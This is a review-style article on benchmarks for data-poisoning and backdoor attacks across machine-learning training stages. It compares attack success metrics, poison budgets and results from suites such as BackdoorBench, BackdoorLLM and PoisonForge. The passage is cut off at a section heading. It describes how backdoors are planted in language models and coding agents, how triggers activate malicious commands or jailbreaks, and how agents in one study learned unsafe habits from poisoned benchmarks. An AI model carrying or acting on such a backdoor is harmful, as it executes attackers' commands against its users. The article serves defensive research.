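# Benchmarks for data poisoning and backdoor attacks across the machine learning lifecycle

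## What are poisoning and backdoor attacks, and where can they enter a model's training?

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples that developers collect. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until the model's outputs fit those examples. In a data poisoning attack, someone changes or adds training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. By the time the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) appeared, researchers had studied poisoning for more than fifteen years, at first in security software and later mostly in image classifiers.

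The survey sorts these attacks by their aim. In an indiscriminate attack on a spam filter, for example, the attacker wants to make the filter worse at everything so that people stop using it. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants to get particular messages through, such as those from one company, without affecting how the filter handles other messages. In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the filter to pass any message that contains a certain phrase. The phrase is the trigger, and letting the message through is the target behaviour. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger is present. In a language model, the trigger might be an odd string of characters, a topic or a writing style, and the target behaviour might be any output.

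Tests usually reveal indiscriminate damage, because a filter that fails at everything fails them too, but they usually miss a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoored model as having learned a conditional instruction and behaving normally under almost all conditions. This is the main reason backdoors need their own benchmarks.

### The stages of training

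A language model is trained in several stages, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) counts each one as a possible point of attack. The stages differ in who supplies the data.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a corpus that comes largely from the public web. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran the whole training sequence at small scale, starting by pretraining models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Anyone who publishes online can, in effect, contribute to such a corpus, including an attacker. The attacker in this study can only publish text. They do not know the model's architecture or the rest of the data, and they have no control over what the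 developer does next.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example inputs paired with desired outputs. The developer chooses the examples, pays people to write them, or downloads them. Hu and colleagues combined general instruction and reasoning data with examples of command-line work and the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of human judgements. They say that data for the stages after pretraining is usually private and safe. That may be true of a large laboratory, but it is a weaker assumption for the many people who fine-tune models on data from public hubs. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) report in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts over 100,000 public datasets. An attacker could upload a dataset there, alter one that others already use, or take a job writing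 examples.

In preference learning, the training data consists of judgements about which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgements to train a separate reward model, which then scores the language model's answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the judgements, without a reward model. The judgements can come from paid annotators, ordinary users or other AI models. A dishonest annotator can corrupt the training data without writing any text, by marking the worse answer as better.

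Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the human judge with a program. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, and a test decides whether it earns a reward. The suppliers are the people who write the tasks, tests and software environments, and anyone who controls a test controls what the training rewards. The closest experiment is *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), which studies coding agents that rewrite their own tools to score better on a benchmark. The experiment is related to reinforcement learning but does not test it, because the agents improve by changing their code. The results are mixed. When the poisoned benchmark allowed a backdoor but did not reward it, neither of the two models tested in one agent system evolved tools that planted backdoors by default. When the hidden tests required the backdoor, agents in two other systems worked out why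 they were failing but did not turn the lesson into a general habit. A subtler benchmark had more effect. Agents picked up a habit of loading data files in an unsafe way and kept it on new tasks where the safe way would have been enough.

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs or output probabilities. Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by a model. In both cases, the training data depends on another model, whoever trained it and whoever wrote its prompts. An attacker could tamper with the teacher, the prompts or the stored outputs. Synthetic data has no fixed place in the training order because developers can use it in pretraining, SFT or preference learning.

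Finally, a developer may release a model's weights, and other people may download them, train them further and publish the result. The supplier is then whoever uploaded the file. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists fine-tuned models on public hubs as a route by which trigger-activated behaviour can reach users. The uploader could have altered any part of the model, which gives them more control than an attacker who slips a few documents into someone else's corpus.

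### Supplying data and supplying a model

Researchers have used "poisoning" for two kinds of attack, and Fendley and colleagues blame this for some of the confusion in the field. They call it "data poisoning" when the attacker changes only the data, which the victim then uses in their own training procedure, and "model poisoning" when the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over a finished model.

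An attacker who poisons data must guess how the victim will train and usually cannot check whether the attack worked, and the backdoor may fade during any later stage of training. An attacker who trains and publishes a model avoids these problems because they can test the backdoor, retrain if it is unreliable, and publish only when it works. However, they need somebody to want the model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* notes that when training is outsourced, the customer can check the accuracy of the returned model, so the attacker has to keep it high.

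Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) show in *Kerkoporta* how much poisoned data a model attacker can use. They planted backdoors in two open-weight models of 4 and 9 billion parameters, which then served as coding agents (programs that read files, run commands and edit code on a user's machine). Their main experiments added about 600 or 1,200 poisoned work sessions to roughly 2,400 clean ones. An attacker who owns the dataset can add this much because they don't have to hide it from anyone, whereas an outsider could not count on getting it into another organisation's dataset unnoticed.

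A model attacker does not need poisoned data to plant a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent, and that frontier AI agents can detect the threat by spotting anomalous edits to the weights. The technique, called Lazarus, involves no retraining (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Backdoors and data poisoning can therefore occur separately, since an indiscriminate attack also poisons data without creating a backdoor. A benchmark that tests only the training data would miss a backdoor made by editing neurons.

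### Three measurements

Whoever the attacker is, a tester wants to know three things about the finished model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. The false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of untriggered inputs on which it appears anyway. Clean performance is how well the model does its ordinary work when no trigger is present, compared with a model that never met the poison. In symbols, let f be the model, x an ordinary input, τ(x) the same input with the trigger added, and B the set of outputs that count as the target behaviour. Then:

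ASR = Pr[f(τ(x)) ∈ B]

FTR = Pr[f(x) ∈ B]

In a hypothetical test, the target behaviour is recommending a particular software package. The suspect model recommends it on 87 of 100 triggered prompts and 2 of 100 untriggered prompts, so the ASR is 87% and the FTR is 2%.

The tester then runs the same prompts through a clean control, a model trained in the same way but without the poison. The control recommends the package on 4 of the triggered prompts and 2 of the untriggered ones, because the package is real and sometimes a sensible choice. So the poison accounts for about 83 points of the ASR, and the FTR is no higher than the control's. Finally, the tester grades the answers to the untriggered prompts. The suspect model gives 78 good answers and the control gives 80, a gap well within chance, so a buyer who looked only at clean performance would see nothing wrong.

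A hundred prompts is also a small sample. Even if the suspect model showed the behaviour on none of the untriggered prompts, its true FTR could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger, a rate that 100 prompts would almost certainly miss. Their clean controls never produced it, as expected when the target behaviour is fetching and running a script from one specific address.

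ASR can also refer to different quantities. Hu and colleagues' headline result is an ASR of 92.7% for their 4-billion-parameter model after all its training. This is a "Pass@32" figure, meaning that they sampled 32 responses to each prompt and counted a success if at least one contained the malicious command. They argue, reasonably, that an attacker gets many attempts and needs only one to work, but Pass@32 is not the chance that a single response contains the command. If each response independently had a 3% chance of containing it, Pass@32 would be 62%.

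Syros and colleagues are stricter in one respect, because they count an attack as successful only if the agent issues the command and the command has its intended effect. In one condition, the smaller model issued the command in 41.3% of triggered trials, but the ASR was 32.7%. The choice of test inputs affected their results far more than this stricter definition did. With the smaller amount of poisoned data, ASR ranged from 85.9% to 100% on tasks resembling the training data, and from 32.7% to 63.4% on five real code repositories that the models had not trained on. Averages can also mislead. The highest FTR in these tests, 5%, was an average across the five repositories, but the model misfired in a quarter of trials on one repository and in none on the other four. Benchmarks exist partly to standardize such choices across papers.

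Syros and colleagues report that planting the backdoor lowered the smaller model's clean performance on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, from 31.0% to 24.1%. A short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks then raised it to 35.6% and left the backdoor intact. They conclude that victims have a direct incentive to adopt such a model. This seems right for the smaller model, although the unpoisoned model had no such extra training, so the comparison does not show how much the poison itself lowers performance. The evidence is less convincing for the larger model, which fell from 40.9% to 35.8% and recovered only to 36.5%. It did pass its starting score when they excluded runs that hit the time limit, but users would still be affected by those runs.

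### How realistic is the threat?

An attacker can poison web data without breaking into any system. Hu and colleagues assume that an attacker can influence pretraining data by posting content online, citing earlier work on web-scale data that includes a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini (one of their co-authors) and others. Zhao and colleagues call it impractical to inspect every item thoroughly at this volume.

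In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, a poison rate of 0.1% of tokens meant about 100 million tokens, or 500,000 documents, and an attacker would need a serious campaign to post that much. The lowest rate, 0.0005%, meant 2,500 documents, which one determined person could manage, and the largest model's ASR was still above zero. But the researchers put the poison directly into a finished corpus. A real attacker's pages would first have to attract the crawler and then survive any filtering and deduplication the developer applies. The experiments therefore provide much less evidence about how hard it is to insert poison than about its effects once inserted.

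Most poisoning outside the laboratory has been crude. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* describes two examples. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot meant to learn language from its users, learned offensive statements instead. In the other case, a group of extremists tagged pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search. In both cases, people supplied bad data to a system that accepted input from anyone. Neither case involved a trigger, and the results were publicly visible.

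Recent concern has moved to coding agents and to the supply chain, meaning the datasets and models that developers take from others. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on the victim's computer. Microsoft's security researchers and its AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, published it on 12 November 2026. Three of its authors also worked on *Kerkoporta*. A backdoor can do more harm in an agent than in a chatbot because the agent can take actions as well as produce text. Besides insulting or misleading its user, as a backdoored chatbot can, a backdoored coding agent can delete the user's files.

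The studies by Hu and colleagues and by Syros and colleagues are demonstrations in which the researchers trained the models, planted the backdoors and triggered them themselves. Syros and colleagues ran their compromised agents in sandboxes, isolated from real systems, and did not upload the models to public repositories. Such studies show that an attack is possible with given resources, but they cannot be used to estimate how often criminals or governments try it.

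In reports of real attacks, "backdoor" can have its older computer security meaning of any hidden way into a machine. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses real malware that borrowed the name of Anthropic's coding agent. The backdoor was ordinary malicious software in an add-on, not something a model had learned. Cases like this show that attackers are interested in people who use coding agents, but they are not evidence of backdoors in models' weights. A shortage of confirmed cases would not be very reassuring either, because a well-made backdoor has no noticeable effects until its trigger appears.

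## Which benchmarks exist, and what does each one measure?

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) introduced a common test for attacks that poison image classifiers, which are models that sort pictures into categories. The test was built to compare the attacks' strength and to check whether any of them would work on a model people might use. Researchers had already published many such attacks, and most of the papers reported high success rates, but the attacks were hard to compare.

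### Image classifiers

The benchmark started with four well-known attacks. Two are backdoors triggered by a small patch on the picture. The other two, Feature Collision and Convex Polytope, have no trigger. For these, the attacker chooses one picture in advance, such as a photograph of an airplane, and poisons the training data so that the model later calls that photograph a frog. In all four attacks, the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels and should look normal to a person.

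When Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt each attack in its original setting, Feature Collision succeeded in 92% of trials, Convex Polytope in 88%, the clean-label backdoor in 86% and the hidden-trigger backdoor in 69%. These rates can't be used to rank the attacks because the settings differed so much. The number of poisoned images ranged from 5 to 800. In one setting the victim trained a model from scratch, while in the others the victim fine-tuned an existing model on data that overlapped with its earlier training data. The Convex Polytope paper did compare its attack with Feature Collision, but it set a hard limit on how far each pixel could change in its own attack and used only a soft penalty for Feature Collision.

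Schwarzschild and colleagues then changed one experimental condition at a time. The original papers had tested Feature Collision and Convex Polytope only on models trained with the Adam optimiser and without data augmentation (the routine practice of randomly flipping and cropping training pictures). With augmentation and the more usual optimiser, SGD, Feature Collision's success rate fell to 51% and Convex Polytope's to 19%. The hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate fell to 18% on ResNet-18, a standard architecture. Developers would make all these changes for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Feature Collision also depended heavily on the exact target picture, and worked only 7% of the time on a mirror image of it.

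The common setting removes these differences. No pixel in a poisoned picture may move more than 8 steps on a scale of 255, and backdoor patches measure 5 by 5 pixels. A fixed random seed picks the pictures and classes, so every attack faces the same choices, usually over 100 trials. There are two kinds of training:

- In transfer learning, the victim takes a network that has already learned general visual features from clean data and trains only a new final layer, on 2,500 pictures including 25 poisoned ones. In the white-box version the attacker prepares the poison with the victim's own network. In the black-box version the victim uses a different architecture.
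- In training from scratch, a new network learns from all 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, including 500 poisoned ones.

The table gives success rates in percent. Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew are newer triggerless attacks that joined the comparison at this point.

| Attack | Original setting | Transfer, white-box | Transfer, black-box | From scratch |
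|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex Polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | – | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | – | 26 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

Bullseye Polytope succeeds 85% of the time if the attacker has the victim's network, 8.5% if the victim uses a different one, and about 2% if the victim trains from scratch. The 85% figure therefore depends mostly on what the attacker knows. The best attack also varies by dataset. Witches' Brew is far ahead on CIFAR-10 when the victim trains from scratch, but Bullseye Polytope beats it by 44% to 32% on TinyImageNet, which has more classes.

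With about 100 trials, a success rate near 8% has a standard error of two to three percentage points, so the ranking within the black-box column is almost meaningless. The table also has no row for an unpoisoned model. A classifier trained on only 2,500 CIFAR-10 images makes many mistakes even without poisoning, and some of the successes counted in the single-digit rates may be such mistakes.

The benchmark has a public leaderboard, and Schwarzschild and colleagues require anyone who submits an attack to post the poisoned datasets so that others can rerun the test. The leaderboard contains some errors. It lists a black-box success rate of 32% for Feature Collision on TinyImageNet, but the paper reports 2%. For the hidden-trigger backdoor, it lists 0%, 4% and 1% on three architectures and gives their average as 2.67% instead of 1.67%.

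*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests image backdoors on a much larger scale and adds defences. It includes 20 attacks and 32 defences. The main comparison tests 12 attacks against 16 defences on four datasets and four architectures, with 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 10% of training images poisoned. The paper reports 11,492 attack–defence pairs, so about a quarter of the 15,360 possible combinations are missing. The benchmark mixes attacks that only alter data with attacks that require control of the whole training run, but it labels which is which.

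Alongside ASR and clean accuracy, *BackdoorBench* includes "robust accuracy", the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly. Suppose a patch makes a model classify stop signs as speed limits, and after a defence it classifies them as yield signs instead. ASR has fallen to zero, but the model still misclassifies the stop signs. Wu and colleagues found that this incomplete repair was worst on the datasets with the most classes, as one would expect, since there are more possible wrong answers.

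They also combine the effects of a defence into a single score, the defence effectiveness rate:

DER = [max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

A defence that cuts ASR from 95% to 5% and lowers clean accuracy by three points scores 0.935. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, which is easy to misread as partial success. A defence that strengthens the backdoor without lowering clean accuracy also scores 0.5, because the formula ignores increases in ASR.

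Most of the defences reduced ASR without much loss of clean accuracy. They did noticeably worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets of smaller images, so Wu and colleagues conclude that future work needs to test defences on larger data. With no defence, a higher poison rate usually meant a higher ASR. But when the defender fine-tuned the model on a clean 5% of the training data, ASR first rose with the poison rate and then dropped sharply. Wu and colleagues suggest that a heavily poisoned model fits clean data less well, so clean fine-tuning changes its weights more. This explanation is plausible, but they looked closely at only one attack, in which the model's accuracy on the defender's clean data was 99% at a 5% poison rate and 92% at 10%.

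### BackdoorLLM

A backdoor attack's successes are easy to count on a classifier, which can only answer with one of its labels, but a language model can write anything. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, tried to cover this wider range of outputs with more than 200 experiments on eight attacks, seven tasks and six models, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, calls it one of the first benchmarks of its kind.

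The attacks fall into four families, and only one involves poisoned training data: the attacker adds examples to the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. In weight editing, the attacker changes the model's weights directly, using a dozen or two examples. A hidden-state attack adds a vector to the model's internal activations, so the attacker needs access to the model while it runs. A chain-of-thought attack puts corrupted worked examples in the prompt without changing the model. This breadth is useful for a catalogue of threats, but a single column of attack success rates (ASR) across the families would compare attackers with very different capabilities.

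The data-poisoning family has five attacks, which differ in their triggers: a nonsense word, a phrase naming a topic, a phrase giving the year, one of these three at random, or all three in the same prompt. Li and colleagues trained with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the nonsense word made the model refuse harmless requests 94.5% of the time, the topic phrase 99.0% and the year 54.9%. (The paper prints the average over the five attacks as 92.1% in one table and 84.1% in another. The second is right.)

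The same trigger can work well for one target behaviour and badly for another. When used to make a model write with a particular sentiment, the year phrase worked at most 13.2% of the time on any of the four models in the main comparison. Li and colleagues suspect that a number such as "2024" is not distinctive enough for a large model to associate with a behaviour. That can only be part of the explanation, because the same phrase produced refusals 93.3% of the time on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2.

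They also tested every original model with and without the triggers, which affects how some results should be interpreted. On a two-way sentiment classification task, the original models gave the attacker's answer on 51% to 57% of triggered inputs, roughly the rate expected from guessing. On jailbreaking, where the target behaviour is complying with a harmful request, the original Mistral-7B already complied with 83.2% of triggered requests. After poisoning, the average across the five attacks was 88.9%, less than six points higher. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, the average after poisoning was 89.8%, but the original model complied only 15.8% of the time. An ASR of about 90% therefore reflects a strong backdoor in Llama-2 but a mostly pre-existing weakness in Mistral-7B.

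The jailbreaking set-up of Li and colleagues uses 400 poisoned examples and 400 clean ones, a poison rate of 50%. An appendix reports results with 300, 200 and 100 poisoned examples, and the ASR with 100 is only five to nine points below the highest. But if the number of clean examples stayed at 400, even 100 poisoned examples would be a fifth of the data. As in the experiments of Syros and colleagues, only an attacker who owns the dataset could count on poisoning that much of it.

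Model size had opposite effects in two of the other families. Weight editing reached ASRs of 92% to 100% on GPT-2 and TinyLlama in classification tasks, but only 57% to 71% on the larger Llama-3-8B. The chain-of-thought attack grew stronger with size. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-2-7B gave the attacker's exact wrong answer 8.6% of the time and Llama-3-70B 84.4%. That answer was a fixed multiple of the right one, so a model had to solve the problem to produce it.

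The success of hidden-state attacks depended more on the form of the test. The 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 complied with direct harmful requests 28.3% of the time without the attack and 25.4% with it. When the model had to choose between a harmful answer and a clean one, it chose the harmful one 25.2% of the time without the attack and 98.5% with it.

*BackdoorLLM* also tests seven defences on the data-poisoning attacks. For jailbreaking, it lists an average ASR of 96.1% with no defence, but this mistakenly repeats the sentiment classification figures. The main results give 84.2%. Against that baseline, fine-tuning on 100 clean examples (83.8%) and four other methods made practically no difference. Only CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens as the model generates text, had a clear effect, and it still left ASR at 42.2%. Using the incorrect 96.1% baseline would make every one of these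 methods appear to reduce ASR by at least ten points.

The same methods worked much better against refusal backdoors. Clean fine-tuning cut the average ASR from 84.1% to 38.0%, and CleanGen cut it to 0.09%. Li and colleagues point out that refusals are nearly identical, whereas jailbroken answers have little in common. If this explains the difference, a benchmark with only fixed-sentence targets would make defences look far more effective than they are.

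### PoisonForge

The benchmark *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, May 2026) assumes a much weaker attacker, who can only add about ten examples to someone else's fine-tuning data. The attacker wants the model to mention a chosen entity, such as a particular country, whenever it performs a chosen task, such as writing a poem from a title. Sun and colleagues call the attack trigger-free because the prompt contains no special word, although the task itself acts as a trigger.

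Each training set has 1,000 clean examples, 50 from each of 20 ordinary tasks, plus 10 poisoned examples of the target task. That is about 1% of the examples and, in a typical case, 1.8% of the tokens. The benchmark covers 12 open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and three target tasks, all of them creative writing. It varies four features of the poison:

- the kind of entity: a year, an animal, a place or a person's name;
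- whether the entity is always the same string ("Guatemala") or any member of a category (any Central American country);
- whether each poisoned answer mentions it once or five times;
- whether the answers run to about 100, 500 or 1,000 words.

On the poem task, with 500-word answers, 11 of the 12 models exceeded an attack success rate of 70% in their worst configuration, and the other, Mistral-7B, reached 57.1%. The highest rate was 91.5%, for Qwen-3-8B with years as the category and five mentions. On three standard capability tests, the poisoned models scored on average within about one percentage point of the originals.

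"Worst configuration" means the highest of 16 results for each model, on the most vulnerable of the three tasks. The average over all 16 was 38.8%. On the other two tasks, expanding a summary into a story and writing a story around given facts, the averages were 22.0% and 12.3%. The maximum matters for an attacker who can test configurations beforehand, while the average is more informative about one who has to guess.

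Average ASR more than doubled when each poisoned answer mentioned the entity five times instead of once, even though the number of poisoned examples stayed at ten. It rose from 26.0% to 57.7% with a fixed string and from 21.1% to 50.4% with a category.

Longer answers were harder to poison. With a fixed string and a single mention, average ASR fell from 33.7% at 100 words to 26.0% at 500 and 11.4% at 1,000. Sun and colleagues describe the decline as monotonic across all models and entity types, but a follow-up in their appendix has an exception. For Qwen-2-7B, when the entity was a year, ASR fell from 35.1% to 4.4%, then rose to 13.2%. Length does not fully explain the low ASR, because in the same follow-up, confining the entity to one part of each poisoned answer raised ASR on 1,000-word answers from around 14% to between 32% and 56%, with the task, length and number of examples unchanged.

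Models sometimes generalized from the poisoned examples and sometimes just repeated specific strings from them. In the year category, the ten poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the models used 39 different years on average. 82% of the years in their answers were not in the poisoned examples, so a search for the exact poisoned years would miss most of them. With people's names, the models mostly repeated the two or three they had seen, and the attack success rate was only 12.7% in the category version, compared with 50.4% for a fixed name.

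The design probably favours the attacker. The clean examples all come from other tasks, so the ten poisoned examples are only 1% of the fine-tuning set but include all of its poems. A developer who wanted a model to write poems would presumably include some clean ones, and the benchmark does not show how many it would take to counteract the poison.

The training method matters even more. The main results all use LoRA. When Sun and colleagues trained three of the models by updating every weight, average ASR was 4.7%, compared with 43.1% for LoRA. They think LoRA concentrates the poison's influence in a small set of weights, but full fine-tuning also used a learning rate one tenth as high, which could explain the difference instead. Training the models to predict the prompts as well as the answers had a smaller effect, reducing average ASR from 38.6% to 17.7%.

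Model size made no significant difference across the 864 configurations analysed. A classifier trained to predict from a configuration whether the attack success rate would be high, medium or low was right 71% of the time for unseen models on the poem task, but only 48% and 38% of the time on the other two tasks. Accuracy on those two tasks rose to 75% and 83% after the average length of the task's input was added as a feature. This is weaker support for forecasting than it seems, because the improved classifier was also trained on two tasks instead of one, and three tasks supply only three values of input length.

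### What the suites cover

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tests 22 models in eight preference-learning scenarios. *ELBA-Bench* (2025) covers attacks that use LoRA-like fine-tuning and attacks that need no fine-tuning. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides roughly 800 backdoored models on which defenders can practise finding the trigger. The stages in the "stage-aware" *BackdoorAgent* (2026) are the planning, memory and tool use of a running agent, so it doesn't belong in a table of training stages.

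Published comparisons of these suites are not always reliable. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues write that *BackdoorLLM* and *PoisonForge* neither vary the poison rate nor evaluate defences. *BackdoorLLM* does both, using 100 to 400 poisoned examples and testing seven defences. *PoisonForge* doesn't evaluate defences, but it does test a second poison budget, and *ToxScreen*'s comparison table contradicts the paper's text by giving it a tick for this. The tick is generous, because *PoisonForge* tests the second budget, 20 examples or 2%, on only one model and one task. ASR rose in seven of eight configurations, in one case from 4.8% to 28.6%, and fell in the eighth from 19.6% to 9.0%. *ToxScreen* gets the same tick for rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, although most of its models use 10%.

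The table below follows the papers themselves where possible. For *ELBA-Bench*, the entries on budget and triggers come from Hughes and colleagues.

| Suite | Training stage attacked | Poison budget | Triggers | Later clean training | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | Image classifiers: from scratch, or final layer only | Fixed for each test | Image patch; none for attacks on a single picture | No | No |
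| Wu and colleagues, *BackdoorBench* | Image classifiers: one training run | Varied, 0.1% to 10% | Visible patches, faint whole-image patterns, image-specific changes | Only as a defence | Yes, 16 in the main comparison |
| Li and colleagues, *BackdoorLLM* | SFT; also weights, activations and prompts | Mostly fixed; 100 to 400 examples in one test | Words, topic phrase, year phrase, combinations | Only as a defence, on 100 examples | Yes, seven |
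| Fu and colleagues, *PoisonBench* | Preference learning | Varied | One type | Not in its main findings | Not in its main findings |
| *ELBA-Bench* | LoRA-like fine-tuning; also attacks without training | Fixed | Five types | Not in its main findings | Little, by its own account |
| Sun and colleagues, *PoisonForge* | SFT | 1%; 2% in one small test | The task itself | No | No |
| Hughes and colleagues, *ToxScreen* | SFT | Varied, 1% to 10%, mostly 10% | Word, phrase, related names, writing style, person discussed | No | Yes, mainly finding the trigger |

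The language-model suites focus on fine-tuning. None of them poisons pretraining data or tests whether a backdoor carries over from pretraining to SFT, from SFT to preference learning or reinforcement learning, or from a teacher to a student through distillation or synthetic data. *BackdoorLLM* comes closest, with a short attempt to remove backdoors by fine-tuning on 100 clean examples. Someone who downloads a model and adapts it might train it for far longer, on quite different data.

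Some individual studies cover more than one of these stages. Hu and colleagues followed backdoors from pretraining through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines several attackers who each poison a different stage after pretraining. But each study uses its own models, triggers and definition of success, as image studies did before 2020. For example, Hu and colleagues' Pass@32 of 92.7% can't be compared with the highest *PoisonForge* result, 91.5%, because the latter is a share of single responses.

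## How should the attacker's budget be counted?

Researchers also state the poison budget in different units, and the unit can decide which of two attacks looks cheaper. Percentages are the usual choice. For their review, Fendley and colleagues recorded the amount of poisoned data in each paper as a percentage. But there are at least four ways to state a budget:

- the share of training examples that are poisoned;
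- the share of training tokens that belong to poisoned examples;
- the number of poisoned examples;
- the number of training steps that contain poison. (A model processes its training data in batches and adjusts its weights once per batch, so a step contains poison if at least one item in the batch is poisoned.)

The table below compares three attacks on language models: the main *PoisonForge* setting of Sun and colleagues, the smallest attack that succeeded on a 13-billion-parameter model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), and the attack with the lowest budget that Hu and colleagues tried.

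| Attack | Poisoned items | Poisoned tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues (fine-tuning) | 10 | about 3,000 | 1.8% |
| Souly and colleagues (pretraining) | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% |
| Hu and colleagues (pretraining) | 2,500 | about 500,000 | 0.0005% |

The *PoisonForge* attack is the smallest of the three by number of items or tokens, but the largest by share, by a factor of thousands. Of the two pretraining attacks, Hu and colleagues' is larger than Souly and colleagues' by all three measures, but the size of the gap depends on the unit. Hu and colleagues used ten times as many documents but only about 1.2 times as many tokens, because their documents were much shorter.

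A percentage also needs a stated denominator. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), a paper on defending image classifiers, defines the poison rate for some attacks as a share of the target class instead of the whole dataset. In a dataset with ten equal classes, its rate of 50% would be 5% by the usual definition. The numerator can also be unclear. For two other attacks in the paper, a stated rate of 50% left only 30% and 40% of the samples benign, presumably because those attacks also alter images the rate does not count.

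*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports the attacker's budget as both a count and a share of the data. With 15 poisoned examples, or 2.7% of the data, the attack success rate (ASR) was just high enough to distinguish from noise. It reached about 50% with 19 examples and passed 90% with 23. A study that tested only one budget in this range could therefore have reported an ASR anywhere from barely above noise to over 90%.

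### A near-constant number of documents

Earlier pretraining studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a 13-billion-parameter model needs 260 billion tokens. To control 0.1% of them, an attacker would have to publish 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. On that assumption, larger models would be safer because poisoning them would take more documents.

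Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the model size and the amount of training data. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and repeated each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

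The target behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can be measured only once the model has learned to refuse them. They used perplexity, which is high for improbable text such as gibberish. They compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

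With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so the budget for the largest model was:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model. Their share was about 22 times smaller for the larger model, but the attack worked equally well. Whatever their size, models also acquired the backdoor after training on a similar number of poisoned documents.

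The results rule out a constant required share, under which an attack that needed 250 documents for the smallest model would need about 5,400 for the largest. The required number of documents may still vary, however. The threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250, and Souly and colleagues tested nothing in between, so it could more than double from one model to another without showing up in this experiment.

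Souly and colleagues then tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German, by resuming training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from a saved checkpoint. They varied how often a batch contained poison and how much of the batch was poisoned. ASR again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, but the model needed more of them when they were concentrated in fewer batches. They suggest that a model must take a certain number of steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. This is the best argument for counting steps, although the effect appeared only when a batch contained far more poison than an outside attacker could expect to place there.

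### The same test in fine-tuning

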